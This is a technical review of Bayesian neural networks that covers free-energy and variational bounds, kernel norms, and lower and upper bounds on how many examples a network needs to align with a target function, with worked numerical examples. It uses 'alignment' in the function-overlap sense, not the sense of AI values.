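# Variational free-energy estimates for Bayesian neural networks: predicting generalisation and alignment with a target

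## Background: posteriors, free energy and alignment with a target

A Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over neural networks. The prior is the distribution of networks with randomly drawn weights, and reweighting it by how well each network fits the training data gives the posterior. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the integral that normalises the posterior. Comparing the free energies of separate groups of networks shows where the posterior concentrates. Researchers use such calculations to predict how many examples a network needs before its output starts to resemble the function behind the data. The integrals rarely have a closed form, so most of the work goes into approximating or bounding them. "Alignment" in this literature means the overlap between a network's output and a target function, not the alignment of AI systems with human values.

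### Network, prior and posterior

A feed-forward network turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output f(x) by passing it through layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the signals from the layer before, its pre-activation, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to it: ReLU, for instance, which sets negative values to zero, or erf, an S-shaped curve. With one hidden layer of N neurons the output is

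f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the d input weights of neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. Deeper networks repeat the hidden step.

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) gives every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. In a layer with n incoming signals, the prior variance is proportional to 1/n, which keeps pre-activations at order one at any network width. Each draw of the weights fixes a function, so the prior over weights induces a prior over functions, p₀(f). Many weight settings give the same function (swapping two hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged), and p₀ sums their probabilities. The total for a given function or behaviour is its prior volume.

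Now add P training inputs x₁, …, x_P with target values y(x₁), …, y(x_P), and write R(f) for the total squared error Σ [f(x_ν) − y(x_ν)]² on them. The posterior is

π(f) = (1/Z) · exp(−R(f)/2κ) · p₀(f).

The ridge κ sets the price of an error. A network with R = 1 loses a factor of about 0.6 when κ = 1, and a factor of e⁻⁵⁰ when κ = 0.01. Statistically, the exponential is the likelihood of the targets if each one equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance κ. (Notation varies: Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, write κ² for the same quantity.)

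### A training procedure that samples the posterior

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a calibrated amount of random noise. Each weight θ follows

dθ/dt = −η ∂L/∂θ + √(2Tη) ξ(t),

where L is the loss, η the learning rate, ξ white noise and T a temperature. After a long run the weights keep moving but their distribution stops changing, and its density is then proportional to exp(−L/T). Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty, L = R/2 + T Σ θ²/2s², with s² the prior variance of each weight. Dividing by T leaves R/2T and θ²/2s². The exponential of minus the second term is the Gaussian prior, so the equilibrium is exactly the posterior above with κ = T. The weight decay has to scale with the temperature, because a fixed penalty at a higher temperature would widen the prior as well as loosen the fit.

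The constants depend on each paper's conventions, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), the noise variance is T/2 and the prior variances are T divided by the weight-decay coefficients. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) includes the prior in the energy, so T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior and lowering T sharpens both the likelihood and the prior. The construction does not depend on the architecture, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses it for the pretraining of a transformer.

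Equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Experimenters discard the early part of a run and average over the rest, as in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024). Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that weights may diffuse slowly through the large region of near-zero loss, or be delayed at narrow passages within it. They still report good support for equilibration, at least in quantities such as outputs and pre-activations, when training uses full-batch gradients and low learning rates. This is weaker than equilibrium in every weight, but it is enough for predictions about outputs. Whether ordinary gradient descent, without the added noise, reaches similar solutions is a separate empirical question.

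### The evidence and why it is hard to compute

The constant Z is the average of the likelihood factor over random networks:

Z = ∫ p(θ) exp(−R(θ)/2κ) dθ,

with p(θ) the prior density of the weights. Statisticians call it the evidence or marginal likelihood, since it is large for a model that made the observed data likely in advance (strictly, the two differ by a constant factor that depends only on κ and P). Physicists call the same integral a partition function. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, sets out the dictionary: the negative log-likelihood plays the part of a physical system's energy, and the prior that of the background measure over its states. In physics the free energy is −log Z times the temperature in energy units. Machine-learning usage drops that factor and keeps −log Z.

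Yallup also gives a form of the integral that makes the difficulty plain. Rank all weight settings by their misfit E = R/2κ, and let G be the fraction of prior probability with misfit below E. Then

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(−E(G)) dG.

Only a one-dimensional curve remains, however many weights the network has, but the part that matters can lie at exponentially small G. If networks that fit the data make up e⁻²⁰⁰ of the prior, drawing random networks and averaging will almost certainly never find one. Nested sampling, a method that descends the curve in stages, has had limited use as a general tool beyond about 100 dimensions, and even a toy network may have thousands of weights. Yallup softens the method's hard cut-offs so that gradients can guide the search, and applies the result to Bayesian neural networks.

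One family of models escapes the problem. If the output is linear in the weights, as in the example worked in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), Gaussian weights give Gaussian outputs. Let K be the P×P matrix of covariances between outputs on the training inputs, and I the identity matrix. The integral is then Gaussian, and

−log Z = ½ yᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹y + ½ log det(I + K/κ).

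The first term is large when the targets are unlike typical draws from the prior. The second grows with the prior's flexibility, because a model that spreads its probability over many possible outputs assigns less to the ones that occurred.

### The variational inequality

For other networks, replace the posterior by a trial distribution q(θ) simple enough to average over. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the evidence into an average under q:

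Z = E_q[ (p(θ)/q(θ)) · exp(−R(θ)/2κ) ].

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the log (Jensen's inequality). Taking logs and changing sign gives

−log Z ≤ E_q[R]/2κ + KL(q‖p).

Here KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q and p coincide and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is the variational free energy, which penalises the trial distribution for misfit and for departing from the prior. Physicists know the bound as the Feynman–Bogoliubov inequality.

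The bound exceeds the free energy by exactly KL(q‖posterior). *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) states this identity for a different model with the same algebra. The bound is therefore exact only when q is the posterior, in which case the free energy equals the average misfit plus the posterior's divergence from the prior. This is the balance of energy against entropy in physics, and a smaller κ shifts it towards fitting the data.

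A single weight shows all of this in numbers. Let f(x) = wx with prior w ~ N(0, 1), and take one training example, x = 1 with target y. Direct integration gives

−log Z = ½ log(1 + 1/κ) + y²/(2(1 + κ)).

For a Gaussian trial distribution with mean m and variance s², the variational free energy is

F(m, s²) = [(m − y)² + s²]/2κ + ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives m = y/(1 + κ) and s² = κ/(1 + κ). Substituting these values back gives exactly −log Z, because the posterior here is Gaussian. For y = 2 and κ = 0.25, the true free energy is 2.40. Using the prior as the trial distribution gives 10. Moving the mean to its best value, 1.6, while leaving the variance at 1 gives 3.60, and then reducing the variance to 0.2 gives the true value.

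If the network has a second weight, so that f(x) = awx, no Gaussian can match the posterior exactly. Flipping the signs of both a and w leaves the output unchanged, so the posterior has two mirror-image peaks. If the peaks are well separated, a trial distribution that matches one perfectly and ignores the other gives a free-energy bound that is too high by log 2, about 0.69. Such a small constant rarely matters. A trial family that lacks the right kind of structure altogether is a more serious problem, because its bound can be far too high without any sign of this in the calculation.

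### Comparing two sets of networks

Restricting the evidence integral to a set S of networks defines a free energy for that set:

F(S) = −log ∫_S p(θ) exp(−R(θ)/2κ) dθ.

A set S of weights has posterior probability exp(−F(S))/Z, where F(S) is its free energy and Z is the unknown normalising constant. Z cancels when two sets A and B are compared, so the log posterior odds of A over B are F(B) − F(A). This difference measures how much the posterior concentrates on A relative to B. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) therefore treats ranking regions of weight space by posterior probability as equivalent to ranking them by free energy. If k regions cover the whole space without overlap, the total free energy is at most log k below the lowest regional free energy. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) uses this bound to approximate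 the total by the lowest regional value.

A set of networks can have low free energy because it is common under the prior or because it fits the data well. Suppose the networks in set A implement the rule behind the data, make up e⁻⁵⁰ of the prior and have a misfit R/2κ of 10. Those in set B are cruder but more common, with a prior volume of e⁻²⁰ and a misfit of 45. Then F(A) = 60 and F(B) = 65, so the posterior favours A by e⁵, or about 150 to 1. With half as many examples, both misfits roughly halve, while the prior volumes stay the same. The free energies become 55 and 42.5, and the posterior favours B by more than 200,000 to 1. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes such switches between competing solutions as first-order phase transitions, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

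Each variational estimate is an upper bound on its own set's free energy, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. If the trial distribution suits A much better than B, A may have the lower estimate for that reason alone.

### Very wide networks and the kernel norm

The prior over functions becomes tractable when the layers are very wide. The output of the one-hidden-layer network is a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian as N grows. A distribution over functions whose values are jointly Gaussian in this way is a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, its covariance K(x, x′), called the kernel, determines it completely. For deeper networks, the kernel can be computed layer by layer. The first pre-activations have covariance x·x′/d, and each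 later kernel is the average of φ(h)φ(h′) over a pair of Gaussian signals h and h′ with the previous layer's covariance. For erf, this average has a closed form, an arcsine. With weights scaled to unit variance, two perpendicular inputs have covariance 0, and an input of squared length d has variance 0.46.

With a Gaussian prior and squared error, the posterior is Gaussian too. Its mean at a new input x is k(x)ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The same function minimises

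R(f)/2κ + ½⟨f, K⁻¹, f⟩,

a trade between fit and a penalty that the prior supplies. To define the penalty, write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x) over test inputs, and split f into the kernel's eigenfunctions, with coefficients f_k and eigenvalues λ_k. Then ⟨f, K⁻¹, f⟩ = Σ f_k²/λ_k. This is the squared norm of f in what mathematicians call the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of K, and p₀(f) is proportional to exp(−½⟨f, K⁻¹, f⟩), as *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets out. A unit coefficient on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1 costs 5 units of log probability. With eigenvalue 0.001 it costs 500.

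The squared norm ⟨y, K⁻¹, y⟩ measures how hard it is for a random wide network to produce a target y. Rubin and colleagues find that, for inputs made of d independent Gaussian numbers, it is of order d for a linear function of unit size and of order dᵐ for a polynomial of degree m along one direction. At d = 40, ignoring constants, it is more than a thousand times larger for the cubic target than for the linear one.

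Ringel and colleagues interpret the norm in terms of volume in weight space. Replacing the Gaussian weights with uniform ones of equal variance leaves the wide-network kernel unchanged, and half the squared norm then equals, up to a constant, minus the log of the volume of weight settings that produce the function. Functions with a smaller norm therefore take up more of weight space. On this account, a network with far more weights than data points need not overfit, because most of the settings that fit the training set also compute a low-norm function.

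As *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) points out, the wide-network limit fixes the kernel before any data arrive, so the network's internal representation cannot adapt to the task. This is a serious defect in a model of real networks. Learning with a fixed kernel is called lazy learning. Feature learning, which is any change the data cause in the network's internal signals, needs either a finite width or a different way of taking the limit. The norm computed from the wide-network kernel is therefore the penalty on a target for a lazy network, and the penalty may be much smaller for a network that can reshape its kernel.

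These tools are older than deep learning. MacKay (1992) set out a practical Bayesian framework for neural networks. He interpreted the error term as Gaussian noise and the weight penalty as a Gaussian prior, approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around a peak, and used the resulting evidence to set the strength of each term. *Learning Free Energy Landscapes Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) still uses this framework to fit physical free-energy surfaces. Hinton and van Camp (1993) arrived at the variational free energy from coding theory, by minimising the expected error plus the number of bits needed to describe noisy weights, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Neal (1996) showed that wide random networks become Gaussian processes, and sampled the posteriors of finite networks by Monte Carlo simulation.

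### Alignment with a target

None of these quantities says directly whether a network has learned the target. Rubin and colleagues use the alignment

A = ⟨f, y⟩/⟨y, y⟩.

The alignment A is 0 when the output has no component along the target and 1 when that component equals the target. Unlike a correlation, alignment depends on scale, so f = y/2 correlates perfectly with y but has A = ½, and A can exceed 1.

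Alignment limits the test error from below. By definition ⟨f − y, y⟩ = (A − 1)⟨y, y⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that ⟨f − y, y⟩² ≤ ⟨f − y, f − y⟩⟨y, y⟩, and dividing by ⟨y, y⟩ gives

⟨f − y, f − y⟩ ≥ ⟨y, y⟩(1 − A)².

The left side is the mean squared test error, so a network with A = 0.1 on a target of unit size has an error of at least 0.81.

Strong alignment does not guarantee low test error. If f = Ay + g, where A is the alignment and g is the part of the output with no overlap with y, the test error is exactly ⟨y, y⟩(1 − A)² + ⟨g, g⟩, and A does not depend on g. For example, with independent standard Gaussian inputs, the target y = x₁ and the output f = x₁ + 3x₂, the alignment is 1 and the error is 9, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 1. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their experiments with three-layer networks and with an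 attention layer (the component of transformers that mixes information between positions in a sequence), strong alignment went with low test error. This justifies inferring low error from strong alignment on those tasks, but another task could still produce a large g.

For a lazy network the pieces combine into a first prediction of sample size. Ringel and colleagues average the wide-network posterior over random training sets and find that, when the typical squared error is well below κ, the component of the target along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor λ/(λ + κ/P). If the target is itself an eigenfunction, that factor is the alignment:

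A = P/(P + κ/λ).

Alignment reaches one half at P = κ/λ. For a target of unit size, this is the ridge times the target's squared kernel norm. If κ = 1 and d = 40, and we ignore order-one constants, a lazy network needs about 40 examples to reach an alignment of one half with a linear target and about 64,000 with a cubic one.

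## How prior probability limits what the posterior can have learned

For a lazy network, the kernel determines the sample size at which alignment reaches one half. There is no such formula for networks that learn features, but in all of them, a small training set cannot make alignment α common in the posterior if random networks almost never reach it. Rubin and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed to reach α.

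### The bound

Let S be the set of networks with A ≥ α. Its posterior probability is

Pr_post[A ≥ α] = (1/Z) ∫_S p(θ) exp(−R(θ)/2κ) dθ.

The squared error R is never negative, so the likelihood factor is at most 1 and the integral is at most the prior probability of S. Hence

Pr_post[A ≥ α] ≤ Pr_prior[A ≥ α] / Z.

This needs a lower bound on Z. The variational inequality supplies one when the trial distribution is the prior itself. The Kullback–Leibler term then vanishes, which leaves the average misfit of a random network:

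Z ≥ exp(−Pk/2κ), where k = (1/P) Σ E_prior[(f(x_ν) − y(x_ν))²].

The constant k is a random network's expected squared error per example. Random outputs average to zero at every input, so k equals the prior variance of the output plus the mean square of the target, both averaged over the training inputs. If each is 1, then k = 2. Putting the two inequalities together gives

log Pr_post[A ≥ α] ≤ Pk/2κ + log Pr_prior[A ≥ α].

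The last term is a fixed negative number, while the term before it grows in proportion to P. They cancel at

P* = −(2κ/k) log Pr_prior[A ≥ α].

Suppose the aligned networks have prior probability e⁻⁵⁰, with k = 2 and κ = 1, so that P* = 50. With 30 examples, their posterior probability is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. With 60 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts anything. Learning therefore requires P ≥ P*, up to a correction of (2κ/k) log 2 if "learning" means a posterior probability of one half. A network can still fail to learn with far more than P* examples. Rubin and colleagues nevertheless report that learning began at about the scale of P* in the cases they studied, and that overfitting can make P* too low an estimate.

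The argument does not require a fixed kernel, so it covers feature learning. It uses no property specific to alignment, so it applies to any set of networks. The test inputs that define the set may follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Width, depth and activation function matter only through the prior probability and, weakly, through k.

### Classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is never negative either, so only the average loss of a random network changes. A network whose outputs are all near zero gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, so its loss is about log C per example. Rubin and colleagues keep this leading term, so log C replaces k.

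Their posterior divides the loss by 2κ, so κ = ½ gives the ordinary likelihood of the labels. At that value, P* = −log Pr_prior / log C, so a behaviour with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 labels with two classes and about 30 with ten. This agrees with counting bits, since a two-class label carries at most one.

The full expansion also contains a variance term that grows in proportion to P and cannot safely be dropped. If the outputs are independent Gaussians with variance s², the average loss per example lies between log C and log C + s²/2, by convexity. For ten classes and unit variance, the range is 2.30 to 2.80. Using log C alone can therefore overstate P* by up to 22% in this case, and a strict lower bound has to use the larger value.

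### A linear network, worked through

Let f(x) = w·x with d = 100 inputs, each an independent standard Gaussian, and give each weight prior variance 1/d. The target is y = x₁. The alignment A is then the first weight, w₁, which has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Reaching A ≥ ½ is therefore a five-standard-deviation event. Its probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which has a negative log of 15.1. The usual exponential estimate of a Gaussian tail, exp(−dα²/2), gives a negative log of 12.5. Here k = 2, so this estimate gives a bound of P* = 12.5κ, or 12.5 examples at κ = 1.

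The true figure is much higher. The lazy formula A = P/(P + κ/λ), with λ = 1/d, already gives 100. That formula requires a typical squared error well below κ, however, and a random network here has an expected squared error of 2. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, remove the restriction with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics for averaging over random data. The formula keeps its shape, but an effective ridge κ_eff takes the place of κ. It solves

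κ_eff = κ + Σⱼ λⱼ κ_eff/(κ_eff + Pλⱼ).

The fraction κ_eff/(κ_eff + Pλⱼ) is the share of eigenfunction j that the regression has not learned. The effective ridge is therefore the original ridge plus the unlearned part of the prior variance. This part acts like noise in the output because there are too few examples to determine it.

In the linear example all 100 eigenvalues equal 1/d, so κ_eff = κ + 1 − A. Substituting this into A = P/(P + dκ_eff) and solving for P gives

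P = d(κ + 1 − A) · A/(1 − A).

Mean alignment reaches one half at P = d(κ + ½), which is 150 examples at κ = 1 and falls to 50 as κ approaches 0. The bound also falls to zero in that limit. Alignment varies between single posterior draws with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the probability that A ≥ ½ passes one half at about the same sample sizes.

At zero ridge and 50 examples, Canatar and colleagues' formulas give a test error of 0.5. The missing half of the target accounts for 0.25, and the rest comes from spurious weights on the other inputs, which alignment does not measure.

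### Where the bound loses

The posterior log probability of the aligned set has an exact decomposition:

log Pr_post = log Pr_prior + log(average likelihood factor within S) − log Z.

The bound replaces the second term with 0 and the third with Pk/2κ. In the linear example, we can compare these values with the true ones at the sample size where mean alignment is one half.

The outputs here are Gaussian, so the closed form for −log Z applies. Its data-fit term equals dA/2, which is 25. For a large random training set its log-determinant term is close to

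½[d log(1 + P/(dκ_eff)) + P log(κ_eff/κ) − P(1 − κ/κ_eff)].

At κ = 1 and P = 150 this is about 40, so −log Z is about 65, while Jensen's inequality shows only that it is at most 150. The decomposition then gives an average likelihood factor of about e⁻⁵¹ among aligned networks, whereas the bound uses 1.

| Ridge κ | P* from the bound | P at mean alignment ½ | True −log Z | Pk/2κ | Lost by Jensen | Lost by "likelihood ≤ 1" |
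|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 150 | 65 | 150 | 85 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 51 | 135 | 5,100 | 4,965 | 121 |

Jensen's inequality loosens the bound more than the other step does. It averages the misfit over random networks, most of which fit badly, whereas Z depends mainly on the rare ones that fit well. As the ridge κ shrinks, the loss from Jensen's inequality grows like 1/κ, while the loss from the other step grows only like log(1/κ).

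Correcting the Jensen step alone would not make the estimate accurate. With the exact Z at κ = 1 and the likelihood factor still set to 1, the threshold rises only from 12.5 to about 22. A likelihood factor of 1 means a perfect fit, but networks with A = ½ fit 150 examples poorly. An accurate threshold therefore requires the free energy of the aligned set as well as that of the whole space.

### The effective-ridge conjecture

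Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes trivial as κ → 0. They expect it to be tight when overfitting is mild, typically when k/κ is of order one. For smaller ridges, they conjecture by analogy with the effective ridge that the κ in the formula should stay at order one, but they leave the proof to others. They also report that the bound can become vacuous under mean-field scaling, a choice of output scale that preserves feature learning in very wide networks.

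In the linear example, replacing κ by κ_eff in the bound gives 18.75 examples at κ = 1 and 6.25 as κ → 0. The true values are 150 and 50, so both estimates are too low by a factor of 8. In general this factor is 2/(α(1 − α)), which does not depend on d or κ. The substitution therefore gives the correct dependence on dimension and ridge, which is good enough for a theory of scaling. But the result is no longer a proven lower bound, and the factor grows near perfect alignment, reaching about 200 at α = 0.99.

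That deterioration is partly an artefact of linearity. A linear network with no explicit ridge has nothing left to act as noise once it has learned its d weights, but a nonlinear network does. Canatar and colleagues analyse kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs, on data spread evenly over a sphere, and find that the network learns polynomials in stages of increasing degree. While it learns the linear part, the kernel's variance at higher degrees acts as an extra ridge, even if κ = 0. An effective ridge of order one is therefore plausible for a nonlinear network with too few examples to learn the higher degrees. This analysis assumes a fixed kernel, so the conjecture remains unproven for networks whose features change during training.

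### A sharper bound for lazy networks

For a fixed kernel, a stronger statement holds for almost any dataset. The kernel's eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution, which is not known exactly for real data such as photographs or text. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, avoid this problem by computing the eigenfunctions for a convenient reference distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, and training on any data they choose.

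The bound takes only a few lines to derive. The posterior mean is f̂(x) = Σ_ν K(x, x_ν)c_ν, with coefficients c = (K + κI)⁻¹y. Let φ be an eigenfunction under μ with eigenvalue λ, and average φf̂ over μ. Each kernel function K(x, x_ν) contributes λφ(x_ν), so the overlap is λ Σ φ(x_ν)c_ν. The matrix K has no negative eigenvalues, which means that c is at most 1/κ times as long as y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

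|E_μ[φf̂]| ≤ (λP/κ) · √(⟨φ²⟩_D ⟨y²⟩_D),

where ⟨·⟩_D is an average over the training inputs. If the target is φ itself, the left side is the size of the alignment measured under μ, and reaching alignment α requires

P ≥ ακ / (λ⟨φ²⟩_D).

The bound depends on the training set only through the size of φ on it. The only condition on μ is that its support contains the training inputs. The inputs need not be independent, and the bound holds for each training set. In the linear example at κ = 1, the bound is 50 examples, four times the general bound and a third of the true figure. It covers only the mean prediction of a network with a fixed kernel, and it too falls to zero as the ridge does. Lavie and Ringel leave open whether an effective ridge can be computed from the reference distribution alone.

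One of their worked examples shows how much the data can matter. The kernel is still linear and the target is still x₁, but the training inputs vary only along the first coordinate, with variance d. Then ⟨φ²⟩_D is about d, and the requirement at α = ½ drops from κd/2 to κ/2. The simple lazy formula gives a drop by the same factor, from κd to κ.

Lavie and Ringel tested the bound with the kernel of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network and linear, quadratic and quartic targets. On 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a sphere in eight dimensions, the bound closely followed the start of learning but missed the later levelling-off because it is linear in P. They then used images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, reduced to 18 dimensions and rescaled to unit length. In most cases, the alignment on held-out images rose within the predicted range of sample sizes. The targets were still polynomials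 of the inputs, so these experiments test the effect of realistic inputs but not of realistic labels.

Alignment measured under the reference distribution μ can be zero even when a network has no test error. Suppose the inputs are strings of ±1 of even length d, and the target is parity, the product of all entries. If the entries of each string in the training distribution are always equal, the product is always 1, and a network that always outputs 1 has no test error. If μ is uniform, the same network has zero alignment with parity. The bound correctly describes how hard parity is but does not show that the actual task is trivial. Lavie and Ringel relate error under the two distributions through the ratio of the data density to the reference density, so the connection is weak when the distributions differ greatly.

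Their most ambitious application is to a transformer with a fixed kernel that learns to copy the previous token. The required number of samples grows at least as fast as the ridge times the context length times the vocabulary size. For a context of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 2¹⁶, the context length times the vocabulary size is about 0.5 billion. They compare this with the roughly one billion tokens after which Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw a related copying mechanism appear in real transformers, but each sample in the bound is a whole sequence, so with a ridge of order one the bound corresponds to trillions of tokens. On that reading, real transformers learned to copy from far less data than a fixed-kernel transformer would need, as expected if they learn features.

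### A sufficient condition: narrow teachers

None of these bounds guarantees that a network will learn. For that, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, study two-class problems in which some network, the teacher, produces the labels. They draw a network from the prior on condition that it classifies every training example correctly. Let p̃ be the prior probability that a random network agrees with the teacher on essentially all inputs. For p̃ < ½ and δ < 1/5, if

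P > [−log p̃ + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε,

then the drawn network has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over both the training set and the draw.

The proof imagines sampling by trial and error: draw random networks one after another, and keep the first that fits the data.

1. A network equivalent to the teacher fits any training set. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, one turns up within the first τ draws, where τ is about log(2/δ)/p̃. The search therefore stops by then.
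2. These τ networks do not depend on the training data. One with a test error above ε fits P independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is below e^(−εP).
3. The chance that any of the τ networks has such an error and still fits is at most τe^(−εP). This is below δ/2 once P exceeds log(2τ/δ)/ε.

Substituting τ gives −log p̃ + log(2/δ) + log log(2/δ), plus a small remainder, all divided by ε. The factor of 3 in the theorem rounds the terms in δ well above their actual size.

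If p̃ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then −log p̃ is 69.3 in natural logarithms. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 1,700 examples are enough by the theorem, or about 1,530 by the unrounded expression. With about 2,000 examples, a companion result shows that for at least 99% of training sets, fewer than 1% of the fitting networks, weighted by the prior, have a test error of 5% or more. The theorem covers only how much data is enough, and finding a fitting network by trial and error could still take around 2¹⁰⁰ draws. PAC-Bayes bounds give a similar sample size for the average error over the posterior, while the theorem covers a single draw.

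The cross-entropy bound put the threshold for a behaviour of the same prior probability at about 100 two-class labels. The two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, because the necessary condition covers every network above some alignment and penalises errors softly, while the sufficient condition covers only networks equivalent to the teacher, a smaller set, and allows no training errors. Both figures grow in proportion to the negative log of a prior probability.

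To make p̃ computable, Buzaglo and colleagues assume quantised weights: each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal prior probability. They also assume that the teacher has the same depth as the trained network but narrower layers, and that the activation function maps zero to zero. A wide network can then reproduce the teacher by copying its weights into a few neurons and zeroing the connections from the surplus neurons to the copied ones. The remaining weights can take any values at all. If layer l has d_l neurons in the wide network and d*_l in the teacher, counting the constrained weights gives

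−log p̃ ≤ Σ_l (d*_l d_{l−1} + d*_l) log Q.

For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and Q = 16 has about a million weights. If a teacher with two hidden layers of 5 neurons exists, reproducing it constrains only 6,061 of them. With ε = 0.05, this gives roughly 336,000 examples, whereas counting all the weights gives 56 million. Giving each neuron its own scale factor makes the teacher even easier to reproduce in this case. A single zero can then switch off a whole neuron, so the number of constrained parameters falls to 4,082.

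The assumption of a narrow teacher is the hardest to verify. No network has zero test error on a realistic image benchmark, so nobody knows how wide a perfect teacher would have to be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound could explain the 25% test error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset only if there were a teacher with 5% of ResNet50's channels per layer and about 159,000 parameters. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists. In a fully connected network, a teacher whose first layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs must also ignore some directions in the input.

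Allowing for an imperfect teacher greatly increases the amount of data needed. If the teacher's own error is ε* and the drawn network may have a training error of up to ε* + ε, the numerator stays the same but the denominator becomes 2ε². For p̃ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, keeping the test error within 0.1 of the teacher's takes about 17,000 examples, compared with about 850 for an error of 0.1 with a perfect teacher.

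With continuous weights, the chance of exactly matching the teacher is typically zero. For two-layer leaky ReLU networks, Buzaglo and colleagues therefore require only that the network match the teacher's labels on the training set, and assume the training points lie at least a minimum angle from the teacher's decision boundaries. On Gaussian data they measured angles close to numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantised weights.

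Their method needs only a lower bound on a prior probability, and one family of weights that copies the teacher is enough to establish it. The necessary condition requires an upper bound, which must account for every way a random network could align with the target.

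## Large deviations: the cost of a random network matching the target

The threshold P* depends on the probability that a random network reaches alignment α. That probability is usually far too small to measure by sampling, and the Gaussian that describes typical wide networks can be badly wrong so far from its centre. Large-deviation theory estimates such probabilities by finding the most likely way for the event to happen.

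### The exponent of a rare event

Toss a fair coin n times. The chance that at least a fraction x > ½ of the tosses come up heads falls roughly as exp(−n r(x)), with

r(x) = log 2 + x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x).

The rate function r gives the rate per toss at which the probability of each outcome decays exponentially. At x = 0.75 it equals 0.131. For 100 tosses this gives an estimated probability of e⁻¹³·¹, about seven times the true value of e⁻¹⁵·¹. That ratio grows only like √n, so it does not affect the exponent per toss. The Gaussian approximation from the central limit theorem gives an exponent of 0.125 instead. Because n multiplies this small difference, the Gaussian estimate is too high by a factor of more than 100 at 1,000 tosses. A wide network's output is nearly Gaussian for the same reason as the number of heads, and the approximation also fails far from the mean.

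The Chernoff bound gives such exponents without a count of outcomes. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(A − α)) is at least 1 when A ≥ α and positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability that A ≥ α:

Pr_prior[A ≥ α] ≤ e^(−tα) · E_prior[e^(tA)].

The best choice of t defines the energy

E(α) = −log inf_{t>0} e^(−tα) · E_prior[e^(tA)],

and the prior probability is at most e^(−E(α)). Rubin and colleagues put this into their posterior bound, so that learning requires P ≥ 2κE(α)/k.

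The best t also describes the networks that reach α. Multiplying each network's prior probability by e^(tA) and renormalising gives a tilted distribution. At the best t, its mean alignment is exactly α and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior is E(α). The energy therefore measures the smallest change to the prior that makes alignment α typical.

If A is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, then log E_prior[e^(tA)] = t²v/2. The best t is α/v, and

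E(α) = α²/2v.

For a lazy network, v = ⟨y, K, y⟩/⟨y, y⟩², where K is the fixed kernel and ⟨y, K, y⟩ is the average of y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over pairs of test inputs.

### How a hidden layer lowers the cost

In a network of finite width, v is itself random. Take one hidden layer, output weights of variance 1/N and a target of unit size. Given the hidden weights, the alignment is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with variance

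V = (1/N) Σᵢ g(wᵢ)², where g(w) = ⟨φ(w·x), y⟩.

Each neuron contributes according to its own overlap with the target. Most random hidden layers have V close to its average, but a rare hidden layer with a larger V makes strong alignment much easier. The cheapest combination sets the exponent:

−log Pr_prior[A ≥ α] ≈ min over v of { α²/2v + cost of V = v }.

Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, derive this form for any Gaussian vector whose random covariance has a rate function. The minimum, which replaces the sum over hidden possibilities in an ordinary probability calculation, comes from the contraction principle. Under this principle, if a random quantity has a rate function, the rate of any continuous function of it at a given value is the lowest rate among the outcomes that produce that value.

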